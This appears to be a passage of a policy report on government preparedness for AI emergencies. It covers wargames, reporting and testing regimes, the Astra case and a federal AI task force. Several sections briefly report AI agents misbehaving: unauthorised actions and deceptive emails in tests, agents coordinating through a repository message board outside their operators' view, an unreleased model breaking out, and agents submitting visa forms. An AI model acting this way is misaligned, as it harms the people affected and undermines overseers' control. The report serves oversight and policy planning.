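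Much of what participants lacked was mundane. For example, nobody had a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could shut down only the riskiest machines. That would require knowing which machines were in use and reaching the companies that made and ran them, some of them abroad. A software shutdown switch might fail if the attacker already controlled the software, so some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines. Two groups raised reasonable concerns about security and civil rights, since an intruder might find a way to use the same switches.

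Participants also wanted a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its owner and judge whether the attack was an accident. Many noted that most people with these skills work for AI companies, so the government might have to borrow them. Other requests were for backup finance, food and health care systems, a private channel to China that both sides had used before the crisis, and ways to deter states from exploiting the confusion. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet links, so officials would need a separate, secure network to coordinate any of this.

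Smith and colleagues drew five playbooks from these discussions:

| Playbook | What it would help officials do |
|---|---|
| Public messaging | Explain the danger and guide people towards useful action |
| International cooperation | Reach other governments quickly, whether the attacker is a state or a rogue AI |
| Targeted shutdown | Take vulnerable infrastructure offline without catastrophic harm to residents |
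| Continuity of AI research | Keep developing and deploying AI for cyber defense during an attack |
| Rules of engagement | Decide how to act against an autonomous opponent in cyberspace |

Participants disagreed about what some of these playbooks should contain. Some wanted the public to help as in wartime civil defense, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The research playbook could also conflict with the shutdown playbook, because companies building new defenses would need data centers that officials might be about to isolate. Someone would have to decide in advance which data centers stay on.

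### A company that says it has built AGI

"Two Moonshots" presents participants with a claim that AGI has been achieved, rather than with an attack. In the second turn, after reports of China's 12-month AGI programme, participants learn that a leading American AI company has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The company wants direct government support.

In the six runs of the exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company had built what it claimed. They wanted the government to have its own means of understanding frontier AI at home and abroad. It clearly needs this to check the company's claims, since a company asking for public support has an interest in making its model sound important.

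The participants then disagreed about how valuable it would be to reach AGI first. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even though officials would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Such action might help American developers but could also make a crisis between the United States and China more likely. Participants who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone's view of how much time remained depended on how they defined AGI, so their disagreement about the definition had also led them to disagree about how fast to act.

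To help AI companies overcome obstacles, participants often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations. They also considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Whether a government should back an AGI project at all is a larger question, but participants wanted an agreed framework for dealing with AI companies before a request for backing arrived.

Participants in Robot Insurgency mainly disagreed about who had attacked, so better intelligence would have settled much of the argument. It would have settled less in Two Moonshots, where two officials could accept the same assessment of the company's model and still disagree about whether losing the race to China was worse than racing with an unsafe system. A playbook can have both options ready, with the facts each would require, but the president would still have to choose between them.

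### The same gaps in other crises

Uncertainty about the attacker also hampered players in RAND's "Cyber Surprise" scenario. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions of it. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system repairs software so quickly that American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan. Many participants wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before they lost it. But they had little reliable intelligence about what the system could do, and could not tell whether China, a runaway AI or someone else had launched the attacks.

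Tracing responsibility is harder still when an enemy combines different kinds of attack. In a scenario that RAND ran seven times, China spreads propaganda that exploits American anger over AI and job losses, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* found that players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. State and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, and might lack a clear way to reach federal agencies or enough knowledge of the systems involved.

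An economic crisis would give officials more time but would strain different institutions. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. RAND recommends real-time labour-market data and emergency funds that lawmakers approve in advance and that are released when job losses reach a set level. Like participants in Two Moonshots, RAND also wants the government to be able to evaluate frontier models itself.

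In some AI crises, officials need other capabilities more urgently than knowledge of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which health agencies could also use against a natural outbreak.

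Governments may also find that their own past decisions limit them. In a scenario used in three European sessions, criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state has publicly funded the model's developer. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of oversight, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the second turn of the exercise, a rival releases an equally capable model whose weights anyone can download, and the government loses the influence it had.

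### Choosing what to prepare

The exercises produce long wish lists without prices, and no government could pay for everything on them. Governments usually choose by ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this fails for AI because experts' forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. They point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The British risk register also treats AI as a long-term pressure instead of a possible sudden emergency. Officials can therefore exclude a novel AI crisis before anyone has asked how to respond to it.

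Their alternative is capability-based planning, which looks for the abilities a government would need in many crises. The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control, the concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They divided each class along three axes with two positions each, giving eight combinations per class. For loss of control, the axes are whether few or many actors have access to the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination, choosing the most severe when several fit, and ended with just under 30. It selected scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and stated the axes openly, which let critics see where its choices might be biased.

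Each capability in this scheme pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" is the ability to cut off an AI system that is already in use. Raters judge each of the 65 pairs against every scenario.

Suppose that thousands of firms use agents built on one company's model, and the agents start to move money without instructions. On day one only the company notices. On day three banks report losses, and on day six the agents begin copying themselves to servers outside the company's control. A rater first finds the earliest moment that meets three conditions: the agents need to be contained, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. Here that moment is day three, because the government doesn't know about the problem on day one. The rater then judges the capability as if officials used it on day three.

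The capability passes the first gate, "applicable", because the crisis creates a need for it. Its effectiveness might be 3 on a scale of 1 to 3, since cutting the agents off on day three would stop them before they spread. It is also "necessary" if no other measure could replace it. Externalities, meaning the damage done by the government's own action, are scored on the same scale, and a 2 seems fair because thousands of firms would lose a service they rely on. The last gate, "deployable", is whether a competent government could do this without special preparation. Containment works less well after day six, so officials would have to find the legal power and reach the company and its cloud suppliers before then. If they could not, they would need to prepare the capability in advance.

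The government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities:

| Decision rule | What a capability needs to pass | Containment in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | Passes |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Fails |
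| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Passes |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human existence | Fails |

In the pilot study, containing a deployed system passed the decisive-only rule in 32 per cent of scenarios, more than any other capability. Mobilising institutions passed that rule in only 4 per cent, but it and joint international action had the highest pass rates under nearly all the other rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this pattern holds, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how much risk to accept.

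That conclusion needs caution. Four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2 and differ only in their other conditions, so they were bound to agree to some extent. The fifth rule, which sets a higher minimum, produced a different order. The pilot also covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and team members supplied the ratings themselves, with no capability rated more than twice. The researchers say they consider the ranking tentative, and a full study would take thousands of expert judgments.

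Their other results are no firmer. They judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so they concluded that lacking any one of those could ruin the response. They estimated the gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more.

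The method also relies partly on prediction. If every scenario counts equally, adding five more cyberattacks to the library raises the rank of whatever helps against cyberattacks. The method gives no triggers and does not measure what any particular government can already do. The "deployable" gate would still help officials sort RAND's wish lists. They can draft a public statement in an afternoon but would struggle to build a trusted channel to China during a crisis.

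### How much weight the exercises can bear

The four Robot Insurgency sessions had 50 participants. Only 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in one session. Another session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and its own AI experts recommended some of them. These participants may be more willing than a typical cabinet to believe that AI agents could run out of control. The exercise offers no evidence of how likely such a loss of control is, because RAND wrote the runaway agents into the scenario, and Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness rather than prediction.

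Some findings matter even when they come from a small sample. If one group of experienced officials cannot say which infrastructure to disconnect first, that is a problem even if other groups can. But a list may already exist that those officials have not seen, as happened with the White House's pandemic playbook, so the government should check its existing plans before paying for a new one.

Participants' policy recommendations are weaker evidence than their requests for capabilities. Players who favoured sabotage in Cyber Surprise would not face China's retaliation, so their choices are a poor guide to what a president would do. RAND also writes both turns in advance, so a good recommendation in the first cannot prevent the events of the second. Participants in every Robot Insurgency session wanted faster attribution, but the exercises have not shown that they would have made better decisions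 with it. Smith and colleagues propose to test this by giving future groups the missing capability, or a draft playbook to criticise.

The capability study and RAND's findings both emphasize containment and international coordination. This agreement is not independent support for RAND's findings, because Mengesha and colleagues took some of the study's functions from published response plans, including RAND's own plan for loss of control.

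Exercises can test more when they include the people who would respond to a real incident. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American infrastructure, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies. More than 50 experts from agencies and industry spent four hours working through an incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The agency planned to use the results in a playbook. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that AI companies now privately rehearse larger disasters, including a rogue AI that damages power, water or financial services. If government and companies rehearsed such a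 disaster together, with real contact lists and no warning, they would find out whether officials could reach the right engineer at night.

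## How would officials learn what AI companies have built, and when to act?

Participants in RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise wanted the government to have its own way to check a company's claim that it had built AGI. Federal officials have had partial ways to do this since 2023, but most of what they learn today depends on the companies' consent.

### A duty to report, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations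 per second, enough to pass the main threshold in under 12 days at full speed.

The reports had to describe a company's training plans, how it protected its model weights, and the results of its safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets officials gather information from industry, and the White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel such reports. The Commerce Department later proposed requiring them every quarter, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) consider the act an unstable basis for compulsory testing, because its information powers serve mainly to find weak points in the industries that supply national defense.

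A compute threshold can alert officials to a model months before anyone can test it, because the company knows before training starts roughly how much computing the model will need. But the amount of compute doesn't measure what the model can do. Engineers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that matter. Officials can sensibly use the threshold to decide when to question a company, but it is a poor basis for declaring an emergency.

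### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's AI testing body, created under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, has continued under Trump. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since replaced "AI" in the name with "Super Intelligence".

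Voluntary testing can work well. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. CAISI's trial attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account. The company and the government both wanted the flaws fixed, but a company has less reason to welcome a test whose result might delay a profitable model.

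CAISI is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives its annual budget as $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the news agency that the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the center's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more attention and money. For a playbook, having testers report directly to the White House is useful, provided that no one edits their conclusions first.

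The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also works by agreement but has more capacity to investigate for itself. During its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). British officials therefore learned of the behaviour first-hand, although the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

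China requires companies to file public-facing generative AI services with its internet regulator and pass a security assessment before release. These checks concentrate on what a chatbot might say to the public. A legal right to examine every model therefore doesn't ensure that a government will ask the right questions about AGI.

Officials can also test a publicly available product without telling its maker. GAO, Congress's auditor, did so in spring 2026 with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information for an attack, spending less than 12 hours on each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO accepted Anthropic's objection that there were too few trials for the results to be statistically meaningful. Covert tests don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose,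 but they begin only after the public has the model.

### The order of June 2, 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld an earlier version of Mythos from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ministers and officials could no longer assume they would have time to prepare for such a model after it went on sale. The Trump administration drafted an order giving the government 90 days with the most capable models before release. Trump put off signing it in May after industry objected. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* names his former AI adviser David Sacks among the objectors. The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

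The third section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model".

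The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a virus, or do most of an AI company's research, would not be "covered" for those abilities alone. This is a serious gap for a government worried about AGI, because automated AI research may be the earliest sign of a capability jump.

The same section asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can:

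- ask whether a model still in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- choose those partners together with officials, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The section closes by ruling out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and a company can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, but the order does not create one.

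Other sections give officials ways to use what they learn. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes in order of urgency. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These provisions may be more useful than early access, because knowing that a model can break into hospital computers doesn't protect them until someone fixes the flaws.

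Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. While officials review a model, it stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Several officials from different offices conduct the review, which may make it harder to say who is responsible for the result.

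Defending the secrecy, an official told Axios that even unclassified documents need not be "broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The government has good reason to hide the benchmark questions, because a company could train a model to do well or badly on them. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because a small company can't plan to comply if it doesn't know whether the framework applies to it, and a cloud provider or hospital that might be a trusted partner doesn't know how to qualify.

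### The accord, and evaluators inside the companies

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company promises its own checks: controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to verify those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

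The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and in November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The reports go to the company's board, which matters even more for a playbook because none of the four promises requires anyone to tell the government that an auditor has found a dangerous model or a broken control.

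Two of the companies have offered something closer to continuous inspection. In a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of waiting for a finished model. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice things that no pre-release test would reveal, such as researchers starting to rely on an unreleased model for most of their work, or a team waiving a safety rule to meet a deadline.

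How much officials can learn from independent evaluators depends on terms that the company can set. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. An evaluator who can lose the contract by writing an unwelcome report is in a weak position, even if the company never makes a threat. Governments could improve these terms with little effort by asking for written conditions that let evaluators contact a named official directly about a severe danger and require the company to tell the same official if it dismisses them or narrows their access. Officials could then treat a dismissal or reduced access as a warning.

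### What should count as a trigger?

Information helps only if officials know what they will do with it. Each trigger for action therefore needs an agreed standard of evidence and a first step that someone has permission to take.

| Trigger | Who probably knows first | How it can mislead | A first step it might justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The company's testers | Tests miss an ability, or the model recognises them | Send government testers and check security |
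| Incident | The company or the victim | Early accounts name the wrong cause | Preserve evidence and warn others at risk |
| Intelligence about a rival | Intelligence agencies | A source exaggerates, or a rival bluffs | Seek a second source and test any public model |

A measured capability gives officials the most warning, because they may learn of it before anyone is harmed. It is also the most open to dispute, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried, which tools they gave the model and how much compute they let it use. Two competent teams can therefore get different results for the same model, and a company under commercial pressure can choose the less alarming one without lying.

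An incident is harder to dispute because it has already happened. But a plan that waits for one will act late, and the company involved may take weeks to understand what happened. OpenAI's researchers traced the agents' coordination in the July Hugging Face attack back to early May, according to Nolan's summary of a conference talk. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had begun leaving one another notes in an internal software repository, which later became a kind of message board. Nobody had been harmed in May, so an incident trigger would probably not have been activated. A near-miss trigger, activated when agents communicate through a channel their operators did not provide, might have given two months' notice.

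Intelligence about a rival is usually the least certain of the three, although Chinese companies make some of the work easier by releasing model weights. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models without needing anyone's permission and published an evaluation of them in September 2025. Such evaluations cover only released models, not any that Chinese developers or the Chinese military may be keeping back. Proof of a secret programme may come too late, so it is sensible to take only reversible steps on the basis of a single report, and to ask for confirmation before doing anything that a foreign government could read as hostile.

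Every trigger could have two levels. When officials suspected that a trigger had been met, they would start the actions that need few resources and are easy to undo. Once they confirmed it, they would start the actions that need more resources. OpenAI followed roughly this pattern in August 2026.

### Astra: a company crosses its own threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets out the dangers the company tests its models for and the safeguards each level of danger requires. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level, "Critical", for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert advice. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed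 Astra's development.

OpenAI had suspected that Astra met the threshold, and on September 1 it concluded that the model did, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This means that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation. The company restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions and said that a version for wider use would follow soon. It warned that the safeguards might also block innocent work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). AFP reported that the rollout began on September 3.

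A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra*. On August 7, officials therefore knew which model was involved, what the company thought of it and what it intended to do. OpenAI was not obliged to give them the test results. Officials also could not assume that "Critical" meant the same as "covered", because OpenAI wrote the first threshold and the NSA wrote the second in secret.

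The voluntary timetable is also tight. The White House had shown companies its framework only three days before the August announcement. If OpenAI had handed over Astra that day and officials had used the full 30 days, they would have finished on September 6, three days after the rollout began. The framework encourages companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so officials would normally start later than that.

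A prepared government could still have done a good deal on August 7 without stopping anything. It could have asked for access for its own testers, checked whether the weights were safe from foreign spies, and used the new clearinghouse to have defenders run Astra against hospital and power-company software first. It could also have asked its intelligence agencies whether anyone else was close to the same capability. Each step needs an official who already has the authority to act on a finding as uncertain as "cannot rule out". Without that authority, officials would probably take the company's call and wait for the next one.

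Ball and Frazier suggest another way to act on such a warning. They think the mass release of a model that is good at hacking could justify using CISA's Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for help to public and private organisations. But the law requires that a "specific significant incident" be likely to occur imminently, and a dangerous capability is not obviously a specific incident. The agency's lawyers should settle whether it qualifies before the next designation.

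OpenAI behaved responsibly here, even though doing so put it at some disadvantage. The case is weaker evidence that the system as a whole works, because a company with less cautious executives, or less money, could have described the same test results as inconclusive. Companies can also change the rules they set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic scaled back its earlier pledge to pause training if its models outstripped its ability to control them, arguing that stopping alone could leave AI development to less careful rivals.

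### Does the voluntary approach tell officials enough?

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The June framework took about two months from signature to the companies' briefing, while the Commerce Department's quarterly reporting rule remained unfinished nearly 15 months after Biden's order. But the White House had announced the first compulsory reports within about three months of the order, so the slow part was turning the demand into a lasting regulation.

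Cooperation also gives the government expertise it can't afford to hire. A company's engineers know how to get the best performance from their own model, and they will explain more to a partner than to an inspector. Ball and Frazier add that companies have selfish reasons to cooperate. If a firm skipped testing and its model then helped someone disrupt an election, the publicity would be ruinous. They also think cooperation is the surest way for companies to avoid a mandatory regime. This incentive works only if companies believe a mandatory regime might come, and the June order weakened the incentive by ruling one out.

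The companies' freedom to choose what they show matters most for internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model it has not released. A review before release does not cover that use. Nolan observes that an unreleased model was partly responsible for the July attack. The problem is worse for AGI, because a company that had automated its own research might prefer to keep the model to itself for months and sell only a weaker one. Officials would then miss the most important system even if they reviewed every product.

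Verification is also weak. The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency with the necessary skill can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST, the standards agency, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centers depend on the Defense Department for contracts, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies, but this would still be better than having a single agency check its own work.

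Some critics find the arrangement too coercive. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that it was a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, from the law firm McDermott, warns that a voluntary framework may become a standard of care, so a court might treat a company outside it as careless. Makers of open models, whom the framework leaves out, worry that customers will prefer models the government has looked at. Thierer could be right, and so could critics who call the scheme too weak, because a powerful company can safely ignore an informal request that a small one has to treat as an order. Publishing the framework would help with both problems.

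### What companies might have to report

Under a legal duty to report, a company could still train and release whatever it liked without needing a licence, but it would have to tell officials certain facts and would face a penalty for hiding them. The duty would apply even to companies that refuse to cooperate, and it would let officials compare companies on the same scale. Congress would probably have to create it, since existing statutes are poorly suited to this.

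Some of this exists already at state level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses Biden's figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The office therefore has a legal right to information about internal use that the president's advisers can only ask companies to share voluntarily. In December 2025, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a challenge to SB 53 succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, federal officials would lose the option of asking California for this information.

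Companies have proposed their own rules. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety policies and test results, with penalties for false statements. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the June order, goes considerably further. It would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI had the staff and skill to do it. Developers would have to undergo yearly independent audits, protect employees who report dangers, and tell the government about serious incidents. Organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess developers' internal deployments and their progress towards AI that improves itself.

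The assessments are the most valuable part because they don't depend on a release. Other parts of the blueprint would suit OpenAI well. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. At its present budget, CAISI might often miss its deadline for lack of people or equipment, and the company could then go ahead without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. The duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", which, read literally, might exclude an unreleased model that broke out during a test, as one did in July. Congress could close that gap by deleting the word "deployed".

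OpenAI would let developers decide whether to release a model. Under a licensing system, officials would make that decision and could stop a model they believed to be dangerous, but they would need far better tests than anyone has today to use that power well. Reporting would be easier for officials to manage, and it would build up a record of measurements and near misses that a later Congress could use to judge whether licences were necessary.

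Mandatory reporting has three drawbacks. A central collection of companies' security weaknesses would be a target for spies, a small agency could receive more documents than it has time to read, and rules that large firms helped to write may burden their smaller rivals. A narrow reporting duty would limit all three. It could apply only to the few companies near the frontier and cover only a few events: the start of an exceptionally large training run, a company's finding that a model has crossed one of its own danger thresholds, heavy internal reliance on an unreleased model for AI research, and any serious incident or near miss, whether or not the model is on sale.

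People also disagree about which agency should receive the reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA is better at assessing cyber weapons and keeping secrets. But a civilian agency could consult the NSA on cyber questions and still explain to the public how it reached its conclusions, which would be much harder for an intelligence agency running the whole process. Whichever agency receives the reports, the first report that a model has crossed a threshold should reach a person on duty that night, with the test results attached.

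## Who would run the response?

A company could already report a dangerous model to someone in Washington at any hour, because the FBI and several other agencies keep staff on duty all night. Officials would find it harder to agree on who should then take charge. The United States, Britain and China all built their emergency systems for other dangers, and differ in how far they have adapted them to AI.

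### The National Security Council and the departments

An American president would normally decide who runs the response through the National Security Council. The vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury belong to it by law, and in January 2025 Trump added others, including the attorney general and his own chief of staff. Deputies and then the Principals Committee do most of the preparation without the president. The council's staff can bring departments together and put options to the president, but they have no laboratories, investigators or emergency crews. Trump cut the staff heavily in May 2025, so fewer people remain to keep a plan up to date between crises.

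The agencies have the people and the legal powers. A directive that President Obama issued in 2016 divides the work of responding to a serious cyberattack. The FBI pursues the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims restore their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence pulls together what the spy agencies know.

An AI emergency would involve more of the government. The Commerce Department employs the testers at CAISI, the NSA runs the secret benchmark, and the Treasury has Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws (White House, 2026). If a runaway model attacked hospitals, four or five cabinet members could each reasonably think they were in charge.

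### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal effort on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President Vance and Hegseth among the other members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

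Accounts differ on the Force's legal origin. ExecutiveGov traces it to Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29. But STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describe that order only as the one that renamed AI. El Cronista adds that Trump's announcement, five days after the signing, did not indicate what authority the group has. No executive order could give the Force powers that Congress has not granted, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. The new name for AI could also cause trouble, since a duty officer can't tell from the words "super intelligence incident" how capable the system is.

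The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day deadline for its report to Trump, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027, and is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House said the group was also set up for 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, the country could lose its AI coordinators around the time they deliver the report.

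CNA and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describe how the leaders divided the work:

| Task | Who leads it | Their regular job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Undersecretary of defense for research and engineering |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
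| Carrying out the White House accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of National Intelligence; National Cyber Director |

The Force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". CNA reports that Sacks is to lead a risk study. He had opposed a longer government review of new models, so Congress may find the study more persuasive if someone with a different record helps write it.

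Reports on jobs and the economy will go to the Department of Labor. That is sensible, but it means that reports of a sudden wave of layoffs would go to different officials than reports of a cyberattack, even if the same new model had caused both.

### A protocol for reporting breaches

Michael's committee is to develop a way for AI companies to give the government early warnings and regular notices of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and "other issues". The system will need a severity threshold, because users find minor jailbreaks all the time and a duty officer could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones.

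The Force dealt with its first case before it had formally met. Agents Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the *New York Times*. The incident prompted the Force's first "action", Gold wrote in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help those affected and patch their systems. The leaders also warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

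The twenty unfinished forms did little harm, but the case points to a limit on any protocol. A company can report only what it has noticed, so a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't help with agents that nobody is watching. The protocol would work better if companies also had to record what their agents do on outside websites and review those records at fixed intervals.

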